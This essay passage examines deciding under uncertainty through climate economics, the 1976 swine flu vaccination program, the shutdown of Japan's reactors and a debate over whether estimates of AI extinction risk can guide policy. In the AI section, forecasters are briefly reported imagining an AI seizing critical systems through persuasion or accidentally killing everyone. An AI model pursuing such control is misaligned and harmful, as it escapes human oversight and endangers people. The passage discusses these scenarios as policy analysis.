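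A later reply, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the prospect of learning favors flexibility more widely than economists had recognized. The exception is people who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another, who have a high γ in the family of functions above. The two papers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Neither supports a general rule that expecting better evidence is a reason to wait.

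### A worked example

An invented case is more useful here than a general rule. Suppose that acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm completely. If we wait and the danger isn't real, we pay nothing. If it is real and the evidence arrives in time, we act late at a cost of 15, after already losing 40. If the evidence arrives too late, we lose 1,000. We could also spend 1 on monitoring, which doesn't prevent any harm but makes it more likely that the evidence will arrive in time. The total costs are:

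| | Danger not real | Danger real, evidence in time | Danger real, evidence too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 55 | 1,000 |
| Wait and monitor | 1 | 56 | 1,001 |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real and q the probability that, if it is, the evidence comes in time. The expected cost of waiting is

p[55q + 1,000(1 − q)].

If p is 10% and q is 90%, this comes to 14.95, so acting now is better. The one case in a hundred in which the danger is real and the evidence arrives too late accounts for 10 of the 14.95. Waiting is better only if q is above about 95%.

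In this example, q matters as much as p, though debates about whether to wait usually focus on p. The value of q depends partly on whether a government would act on the evidence it received. Someone can be right that a danger is improbable but wrong to wait because they overestimated their chances of finding out in time.

Suppose monitoring raises q to 99%. The expected cost, including the price of monitoring, falls to 7.445, about half the cost of plain waiting and a quarter less than acting now. Monitoring is then the best of the three options for any p from about 1.2% to 14%, so someone who thinks the danger is 2% likely and someone who thinks it is 12% likely should both choose it. Without monitoring, the first should wait and the second should act now, because acting now beats plain waiting only when p is above about 6.7%.

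But the monitoring has to be good. If p is 10% and monitoring raises q only to 95%, the expected cost is 11.225 and we should act now. Monitoring that nobody will act on is even worse, because it costs 1 and doesn't raise q.

The example also assumes that the evidence never produces a false alarm. Suppose that, when the danger isn't real, there is a 10% chance that a false alarm leads us to pay the 15 for late action. That raises the expected cost of monitoring by 1.35, to about 8.8. Monitoring is still the best choice, though by a smaller margin.

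With different numbers, waiting could easily be the better choice. If learning too late led to a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, waiting would cost only 5.95. Anyone arguing honestly for waiting therefore has to say how bad it would be to learn too late.

### Why a wider range can mean more danger

Uncertainty can matter even if people never learn more, because a wide range of possible outcomes can raise the average damage.

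Suppose that damage rises with the square of the warming, so that 2°C does four times as much damage as 1°C. If a doubling of CO₂ is certain to cause 3°C of warming, it does 9 times as much damage as 1°C would. If it is equally likely to cause 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the average warming is still 3°C, but the damage is either 2.25 or 20.25 times as much, which averages 11.25. The uncertainty raises the expected damage by 25%. If damage rises with the cube of the warming, the increase is 75%.

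This happens whenever damage is convex, meaning that each additional degree does more harm than the one before. A bad surprise then adds more harm than an equally large good surprise prevents. So someone who says only that warming might be much less than scientists expect leaves out half of the relevant information. If it might equally be much more, the uncertainty is a reason to spend more on prevention.

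Damage doesn't have to be convex. Once a coral reef is dead, further warming can't do it much more harm, and if all damage leveled off like this, uncertainty would lower the expected damage. The claim also requires the range of estimates to widen in both directions. New doubts that apply only to the highest estimates lower the expected damage.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit. In a series of possible catastrophes, each half as likely as the last but three times as damaging, each one adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the one before. The sum grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite, even though the worst catastrophes are almost impossible. If each were only a quarter as likely as the last, each would add 0.75 times as much as the one before, and the sum would be finite. The expected loss in such a series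 is finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow.

Weitzman's dismal theorem applies this to climate change. Write future consumption as e^(−y), so a larger y means a worse loss. With the value functions described above, an extra unit of consumption in that future is worth e^(γy), which grows exponentially with y. If y follows a bell curve, the probability of large losses shrinks faster than this value grows, so the average value of an extra unit is finite. But people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses shrinks much more slowly, roughly as an inverse power of y. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost anything today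 to have slightly more in the worst futures.

Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. Capping the possible loss makes the answer finite, but it then depends heavily on the cap, and no one has good evidence for where to set it. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change may depend mostly on guesses about extreme outcomes, and that analyses that omit those outcomes can seem far more precise than they are.

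William Nordhaus, whose climate model is among the most widely used, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Neither condition follows from scientific uncertainty about the climate. A fat tail for temperature, for example, does not imply a fat tail for economic loss.

Nordhaus also objected that the same reasoning would require unlimited spending against any danger with a similar tail, such as an asteroid impact. If several dangers each justify spending everything we have, we can't use the theorem to decide how to divide the money. Nor can we use it to rank two climate policies that both leave some chance of the worst outcomes, because the expected loss is infinite under either.

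Nordhaus's objections seem decisive against the literal theorem, but they weaken Weitzman's more modest conclusion much less. An analyst who considers only the best estimate of warming leaves out some of the strongest reasons for acting. Anyone who either ignores the extremes or relies on them has to defend a view about them.

### What delay costs

Estimates of the cost of waiting vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Global Warming Catastrophes and the Costs of Delaying Action to Reduce Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Parry 1992) examines how much harder it would be to stabilize greenhouse gases quickly if governments delayed cuts and the problem then proved serious. In its simulations, the policies then proposed for the next fifteen years made little difference to that difficulty.

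Five years later, Ha-Duong and colleagues estimated that waiting until 2020 would add as much as 72% to the cost of staying below 450 parts per million. The two results conflict less than they appear to. A modest policy may achieve so little that postponing it hardly matters. The effect of delay also depends on how close the limit is. In Ha-Duong and colleagues' model, the same delay adds at most 10% if the limit is 550. Waiting in 1992 could have been reasonable for someone who expected a high limit, but the argument gets weaker each time a government repeats it, because the concentration has risen in the meantime.

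Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) found a similar pattern using methods from finance. They treated CO₂ in the air as an asset that loses money and asked what people should pay to hold less of it, given how much they dislike risk. In their model, the price of carbon starts high and is expected to fall as technology improves and insurance against climate damage becomes less valuable. The cost of delaying a carbon price rises roughly with the square of the delay, so waiting five years costs about 25 times as much as waiting one. The result is sensitive to assumptions about risk and damage and should not be read as a forecast. But if the pattern is right, a government that can cheaply delay for one year can't assume that delaying for ten would cost only ten times as much.

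These estimates measure what people lose by waiting, and the loss may be worthwhile if they learn enough in return. But with climate change, some of the most useful evidence comes from the warming itself. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) model a world in which nobody knows how harmful climate change will be and people find out by living through it. They conclude that the carbon price should grow faster than the economy while past warming is too slight to reveal the long-run damage, and more slowly once the warming starts to provide that information. In their model, a lack of visible damage early on does not justify letting the price fall behind, because the planet has not yet warmed enough for anyone to learn much from it.

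## Swine flu in 1976: early action that proved unnecessary

In 1976 American health officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a feared influenza epidemic rather than wait for more evidence, although nobody would state how likely the epidemic was. It never came, and the vaccine appears to have given some recipients a paralyzing nerve disorder. People soon called the program a fiasco. But a decision can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out badly, so the result alone does not show whether the officials should have waited.

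### An outbreak at one army camp

Many of the new recruits who arrived in January 1976 at Fort Dix, a New Jersey training camp with about 19,000 people, caught respiratory infections, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). One who refused to go to the hospital died after an overnight hike. Most of the influenza cases were A/Victoria, the usual strain at the time. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified virus from four of the men, including the one who died, as swine influenza, which normally infects pigs.

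The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician. The next administration had asked them to draw lessons from the affair. They report thirteen sick men, one death and up to 500 infections, which meant the virus had passed from person to person. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the time recalls about 200 infections and says the disease was mostly mild.

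Scientists blamed a related virus for the pandemic of 1918, which caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Young, healthy people died in the greatest numbers. A virus of this type had not circulated among people for about fifty years, so hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it.

The outbreak also fitted two theories about when pandemics occur. One was that old strains return once enough people have been born who were never exposed to them. The other was that pandemics come every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just argued for the eleven-year cycle in the *New York Times*. Three pandemics give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle, and the cycle did not continue. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections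 on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, quote a newspaper report from July 2005 that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic.

There were also reasons to doubt that a catastrophe was coming. Swine influenza was mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s. Doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many patients in 1918. By March, the last month of the northern influenza season, investigators had found no human outbreak outside Fort Dix.

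### "Unknown" as a reason to act

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on immunization agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them seem to have privately put the probability between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting because these were personal judgments, not scientific findings. Few expected the virus to be as severe as in 1918, and even Kilbourne, who thought a pandemic very likely, expected a fairly mild one. A repeat of 1918 would have required the virus to be both widespread and severe. If the chance of each was 2%, the chance of both was one in 2,500.

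Accounts of the danger then became more exaggerated. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that cited the deaths of 1918 and spoke of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza. On 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* says that none of the advisers had equated the virus with the 1918 virus and that the speculation was in the news media. But the CDC itself had mentioned 1918 when it briefed reporters in February.

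Mathews asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". He took this to mean that it was greater than zero, which he thought was enough to require action if there was still time. He was using uncertainty to justify action, whereas the tobacco companies had used it to justify inaction, but uncertainty alone doesn't establish whether the danger is above the break-even probability. Almost any new virus has some chance of causing a pandemic, so Mathews's rule would require a national vaccination program for nearly every one.

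The advisers' private estimates of the probability of a pandemic would have been useful. The program was to cost $135 million. Hansen and Tickner report that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, counting deaths, medical care and lost work. If vaccination prevented half of such a loss, the program would break even at a probability of about 4% for a pandemic like that of 1957 and 7% for one like that of 1968. On these figures, an adviser who put the probability at 20% should have supported the program, while one who put it at 2% should have had doubts. The threshold would be lower for a repeat of 1918 and higher if side effects were counted. Even with such a wide range of estimates, the president could have seen that his experts' agreement depended on the odds each of them assumed.

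### The proposal to make the vaccine and wait

Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in hens' eggs, and they needed a decision by late March to have enough eggs for the next winter. Sencer's memo therefore called the situation "go or no go". But the deadline applied only to making the vaccine, not to deciding whether to inject it.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor and one of the advisers, wanted to make the vaccine and store it until there was more evidence of spread. He thought doctors should be reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million bodies without a clear need. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting remembered that he also asked at what point in the preparations or the progress of the disease officials would switch from vaccinating everyone to stockpiling, but he got no answer.

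Alexander repeated the proposal in a letter to Sencer in April. He wrote that officials could still be cautious if no significant outbreaks had occurred by September. If the virus appeared again, in the United States or the Southern Hemisphere, "the subject is dead". This was a much better appeal to uncertainty than DuPont's promise to act on "reputable evidence", because Alexander said what evidence would change his mind and when he expected it. The southern winter would provide some of that evidence before the northern one began. He also did not want to delay making the vaccine, which was the slowest step.

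Sencer objected that influenza would spread faster than stockpiled vaccine could be given. A vaccine takes about two weeks to give immunity, while an infected person falls ill within days and may board a plane. The CDC later estimated that vaccinating the country would take two to three months and that a pandemic strain could be everywhere in less than two. There was a precedent in 1957, when only about a quarter of the vaccine had been given before massive outbreaks began. If Sencer was right, waiting had little option value, because the evidence would come too late to act on.

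Officials also had reasons unrelated to speed. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, deputy budget director Paul O'Neill saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

President Gerald Ford sought other opinions. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. The organizers had left out Alexander. Everyone supported the program in a show of hands, and nobody spoke when Ford asked for objections. One of the experts later regretted not telling Ford that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. That afternoon Ford asked Congress for enough money to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

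By June Sabin had come to favor stockpiling the vaccine. He wanted to train volunteers in advance to vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of an outbreak. The CDC thought this unworkable, but its staff assumed in their study that many workers would be recruited only after an emergency began and that clinics would close on Sundays. One state health commissioner who held back his program claimed afterwards that he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks. Nobody seems to have tested either side's estimate, although a trial in one city would have cost little compared with the national program.

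Neustadt and Fineberg list seven faults in the officials' decision-making, including overconfidence in theories based on little evidence. Two are directly relevant to the stockpile. Officials committed themselves to "deciding more than had to be decided" by treating manufacture and vaccination as a single choice, and they did not prepare to reconsider. Sencer said he had reconsidered the program three times, but without Alexander's criteria, officials had not agreed on what result would stop it. The first advice in the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, is on how to build a basis for reviewing a program.

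Neustadt and Fineberg wrote after the virus had not returned, and they admit they had the benefit of hindsight. Kilbourne was not persuaded, and in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* he defends his "unyielding position" in favor of immediate vaccination as the best that science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

### From October to December

Officials had hoped to start vaccinating in July. But trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress passed a law on liability. Vaccination began on 1 October.

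The delay gave officials the pause Alexander had wanted, but they made little use of it. The southern winter passed without any sign of swine influenza. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. A test on six people can't show much about a virus that might kill one person in a thousand. Still, everything officials had learned since March made a catastrophe less likely, yet they went ahead with the original plan.

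By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disorder affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. On these early figures, the vaccine added roughly four to ten cases per million people vaccinated, or 160 to 400 among 40 million. The government suspended the program on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

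The CDC noticed the link because it had built an unusually good surveillance system for the program. The epidemiologist in charge, Michael Hattwick, had expected some neurological complications. But nobody had planned for a rare side effect if the pandemic did not arrive, even though every case would then be hard to justify.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare spent over $100 million on the program, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the government another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses. Stopping the swine influenza vaccine also meant stopping the A/Victoria vaccine, because manufacturers had combined the two. When A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the department's new Secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the combined vaccine despite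 the side effects, and he chose to release it.

### A bad outcome or a bad decision?

If the virus had returned that autumn and been about as deadly as the 1968 pandemic, which killed some 33,000 Americans, a few hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome would have drawn much less attention. Alexander's proposal might now be a famous example of reckless delay. Ford would have made the same choice on the same evidence. People would probably have criticized him anyway, for not starting vaccinations until October and for having no plan ready for children. One of his advisers had predicted in March that if a pandemic came, nothing they had done would seem enough.

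Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate everyone was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight. Their view is easiest to accept for the decision to make the vaccine, because waiting would have ruled out using it. The decision to start injections in October is harder to defend, since officials had six more months of evidence by then.

A rough calculation shows how much that evidence might have mattered. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a pandemic virus would have had an 80% chance of appearing somewhere by October. When none appeared, the probability of a pandemic should have fallen to about 2%. If the vaccine fully protected the 40 million people who received it, about a fifth of the population, it would have saved about 6,600 lives in a pandemic like that of 1968. At a 2% chance of such a pandemic, the expected number of lives saved was about 132. If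 Guillain-Barré syndrome killed about the same share of patients as in the early reports, the vaccine would have caused roughly 10 to 20 deaths.

So vaccinating in October could be better than never vaccinating, even at 2%. But Alexander and Sabin proposed stockpiling the vaccine and waiting. If a stockpile could have saved 90% of the same lives, waiting would have given up about 13 expected lives and avoided 10 to 20 deaths from the vaccine, so the two options would have been nearly equal. If it could have saved only half, officials were right not to wait. These estimates are too rough to settle the question, but the choice seems to have depended heavily on how fast states could vaccinate people.

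### How common are false alarms?

One expensive false alarm says little about how often they happen. The review by Hansen and Tickner, which found four among 88 alleged cases, is an attempt at a count. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts in industry and elsewhere, and then compared each alleged false alarm with the conclusions of scientific bodies. The "high confidence" they required before calling an alarm false meant 67% or more. Their list breaks down as follows:

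| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Science still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine influenza |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the American government's slowness to permit food irradiation; and the planting of extra corn in 1971 in case a blight returned. The blight did return but did much less damage than the year before, so that alarm was false only in overestimating the danger.

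Most of the sample came from a few books by critics of regulation, so it was not random and might contain an unusually large share of false alarms. But those critics could also have missed many small or forgotten ones. If we count only the real risks and the false alarms, one case in eight was a false alarm. That rate can't be applied to precautions in general, because it comes from regulations that somebody had already criticized.

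The definition also leaves out much of what the critics complain about. They object to excessive regulation of minor risks as well as to regulation of imaginary ones, but Hansen and Tickner count only the second. They classify acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive forests, although a government assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. The damage shows that the danger existed, but not that any particular measure against it was justified. The definition also excludes the vaccine scare because no government restricted the vaccine, even though many British parents refused it for their children because of a false alarm.

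Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They conclude that false alarms are too rare to justify avoiding warranted precautions. Even if false alarms are that rare, a single one can be very expensive, and a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good.

### Closing Japan's reactors

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was not a false alarm. Afterwards all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, power companies burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi examined whether the higher prices caused deaths.

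To estimate the effect, the researchers first measured how much less energy people used when the price rose, and then how deaths changed in very cold weather, when people most need heating. It is normally hard to isolate the effect of price on energy use, because demand also affects price. But the shutdown had raised prices for reasons unrelated to how warm people wanted their homes, so the researchers could treat the increase as something like an experiment. They found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather.

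In the 2019 version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. In a research brief of the same name summarizing that version, Neidell and colleagues attribute an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cite a projection of 130 from radiation, though no one had yet traced any death directly to radiation. If the results hold for the whole country, deaths from higher prices probably exceeded this total within four years.

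The extrapolation is open to question, since regions with different winters and heating may respond differently to prices. The comparison is also complicated because nine-tenths of the deaths on the accident's side came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened, so the shutdown should be judged by the deaths it could prevent from a possible second accident.

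If higher prices killed as many people in four years as the Fukushima accident, about 340 a year, then closing the reactors saved lives only if it prevented at least 340 expected deaths a year. That would require a 25% annual chance of another accident as deadly as Fukushima, or a 2.5% chance of one ten times as deadly. Counting contaminated land would lower these thresholds, while counting the health effects of burning more fossil fuel would raise them. The thresholds also assume that the government could not have helped people pay for heating, which might have prevented many of the deaths even with the reactors closed.

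Immediately after the accident, nobody could rule out the same weaknesses in other reactors. A short shutdown would have allowed time to inspect them, and ending it before winter would have avoided most of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues describe. The longer the reactors stayed closed, the more the case for keeping them closed depended on what the inspections had found.

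## AI: the argument that extinction risk cannot be quantified

The advisers who met about swine flu in 1976 could compare the new virus with those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Nobody has a comparable record for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence, but some people still estimate its probability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said on British television in September 2026 that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

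Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and doctoral student Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to using these estimates to make laws, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a controversial belief they could reasonably reject. In their view, a forecaster's word is not enough, just as nobody would prepare for aliens because two professors announced an 80% chance of a landing.

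### What could justify a number

Most estimates of risk come from counting similar events in the past. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and the choice of class affects the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change the estimate for car accidents by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

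Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI extinction differs from other events only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

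A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. This method works because asteroid impacts are purely physical, whereas the outcome with AI depends on inventions and on how governments behave. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain, but that assumption is much weaker than any in the asteroid calculation. It also has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

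Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can rely only on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

### The 2022 tournament

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 and which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and "superforecasters", Tetlock's term for skilled forecasters who tend to have training in combining information and avoiding common biases, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

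| | A quarter of the group was below | Median | A quarter of the group was above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read on the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The median estimates of the experts and the superforecasters differ about eightfold, which is a large disagreement after months of discussion. An expert at the top of this range and a superforecaster at the bottom differ by a factor of at least 100.

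The participants did not base their written reasons on quantitative models, especially when describing what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some imagined an AI gaining control of critical systems through persuasion, and others imagined one accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study by the organizers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

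The organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because they could not wait until 2100 to score the answers and could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. In tests on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will answer. With AI, participants may find little evidence however hard they work, and anyone who enters a second tournament can look up the medians from the first. If the answers are closer together next time, it may only be because everyone started from the same published figures.

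### Could a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who can't explain their estimate of a very unlikely event can't justify it by pointing to past successes, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate small risks.

Forecasting contests commonly use one of two scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it, while another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about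 a trillion to have the same chance of the better Brier score.

These figures follow from the size of the floor, which we can call ε. Here ε is 0.01.

1. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of all events.
2. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is about the size of ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about ε² and ε³.
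3. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N forecasts, the average score therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
4. The advantage becomes visible only when this standard deviation is smaller than the advantage itself. Leaving out constants, which roughly cancel, that requires

N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score, and

N ≈ 1/ε⁶ = 100⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

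Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record that they systematically overestimate small risks. But the calculation assumes that the two forecasters being compared answer different questions, so a lucky set of questions can easily hide a tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, neither gets a luckier set, and their scores are identical on every event with a probability above 1%. Detecting the bias then takes roughly 100,000 questions with either score, of which only about 1,000 concern events below 1%. As a rough check, if 1,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen, while the forecaster who overestimates small risks expects ten.

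Larger errors show up after fewer forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% figures were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. So asking a forecaster about enough unlikely events can reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks.

This does little to support forecasts of extinction. Three hundred good forecasts about banks, elections and earthquakes would show that a person handles small probabilities well, but not that the person knows anything about superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with the example of a brilliant election forecaster who suddenly predicts aliens. The main obstacle is the lack of similar cases, so the trillion forecasts add less to the argument than they seem to. The same obstacle makes it hard to defend Narayanan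 and Kapoor's claim that anyone who relies on the tournament at all should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects.

### Do forecasters exaggerate?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easy for them to imagine it changing the world for the worse. Among those who work on AI safety, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Many forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that has worried about AI for years. Averaging the estimates can't remove a bias that most of the group shares.

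Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules push forecasters toward high numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure of the true figure therefore does best to report the average of the possible values, which a few large values can pull up. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 90% likely to be 0.01% and 10% likely to be 10% would report about 1%, despite thinking the true figure is probably 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, 0.01%, may better express what that person believes. The average is still the right number for deciding whether to pay for protection, because the expected loss is the probability times the damage (p × D), and a one-in-ten chance that p is large raises that loss.

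In a footnote they say that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they call these reasons less persuasive and don't discuss them. They explain that people who cite high estimates to justify restricting freedom must defend those estimates against the charge of exaggeration. This burden of proof may be a fair way to decide which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk. Employees of AI companies, for example, could play down the danger because their careers and shares depend on continued development. A government that wants the best estimate has to consider underestimation as well as exaggeration.

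### What they want governments to do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, and to respond more quickly to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase extinction risk. They also reject arguments that resemble Pascal's wager, in which a vast possible loss outweighs any doubt about its probability.

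A policy that burdens some people more than others needs an especially good explanation. A ban on releasing "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, would take something valuable from the people and companies that use them. The government would have to tell them why, and "experts put the risk at 3%" would not explain much if the experts could not say how they arrived at that number.

Narayanan and Kapoor are happy to use forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check those forecasts and learn who is good at making them. In 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they accepted this forecast, they would agree that managing the transition safely should be a global priority. But Metaculus's question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics,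 physics and computer science, and they thought exam results revealed little about AI's effects on the world. Their response at least shows what kind of evidence would change their minds, though it is much less specific than Russell Alexander's conditions for using the swine flu vaccine.

### If nobody knows, is the risk low?

The most obvious reply is that an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. If the risk cannot be quantified, nobody can show that it is one in a million rather than 10%. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, accepts that uncertainty makes delay tempting but adds that "delay carries its own risks".

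This reply doesn't refute the 2024 essay, which mostly claims that the numbers lack support, but it does apply to the prediction that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction, because that is also a claim about an unprecedented event. A reasonable defense is that people can often judge the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the danger, just as they can see that locking a fire exit is a bad idea without knowing how likely a fire is. But this defense requires a convincing account of how restrictions would backfire, which the 2024 essay left to a later essay.

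Some forecasters reply instead that people are easier to hold to account when they give numbers. Words such as "unlikely" and "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers can also reveal contradictions that would go unnoticed in words. Suppose someone says that the chance of extinction by AI is one in a million, that the chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down a national power grid is 1%, and that after such an attack they would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

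Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves found numbers useful for this purpose. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. But being consistent does not make a set of estimates more than guesses. Forecasters can also point to successes such as Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for wars.

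### When a range is enough

Policy makers may not need a precise probability of extinction. Under the break-even formula from the first section, a measure is worthwhile if that probability, p, is above C / (e × D), where C is the measure's cost, D is the loss and e is the share of the risk the measure removes. If D counts only the 8 billion people now alive, at $1 million per life, and the measure removes one-hundredth of the risk, e × D is $80 trillion.

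If the measure costs $10 billion, the break-even probability is about 0.01%. Every figure in the tournament table is well above that, except the one too close to zero to read. The AI experts and most of the superforecasters could therefore support the measure without settling their disagreement. If it costs $1 trillion, the break-even probability rises to 1.25%. More than half of the AI experts would then favor the measure, while more than three-quarters of the superforecasters would oppose it. The choice would depend on whose guess one believes, which is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

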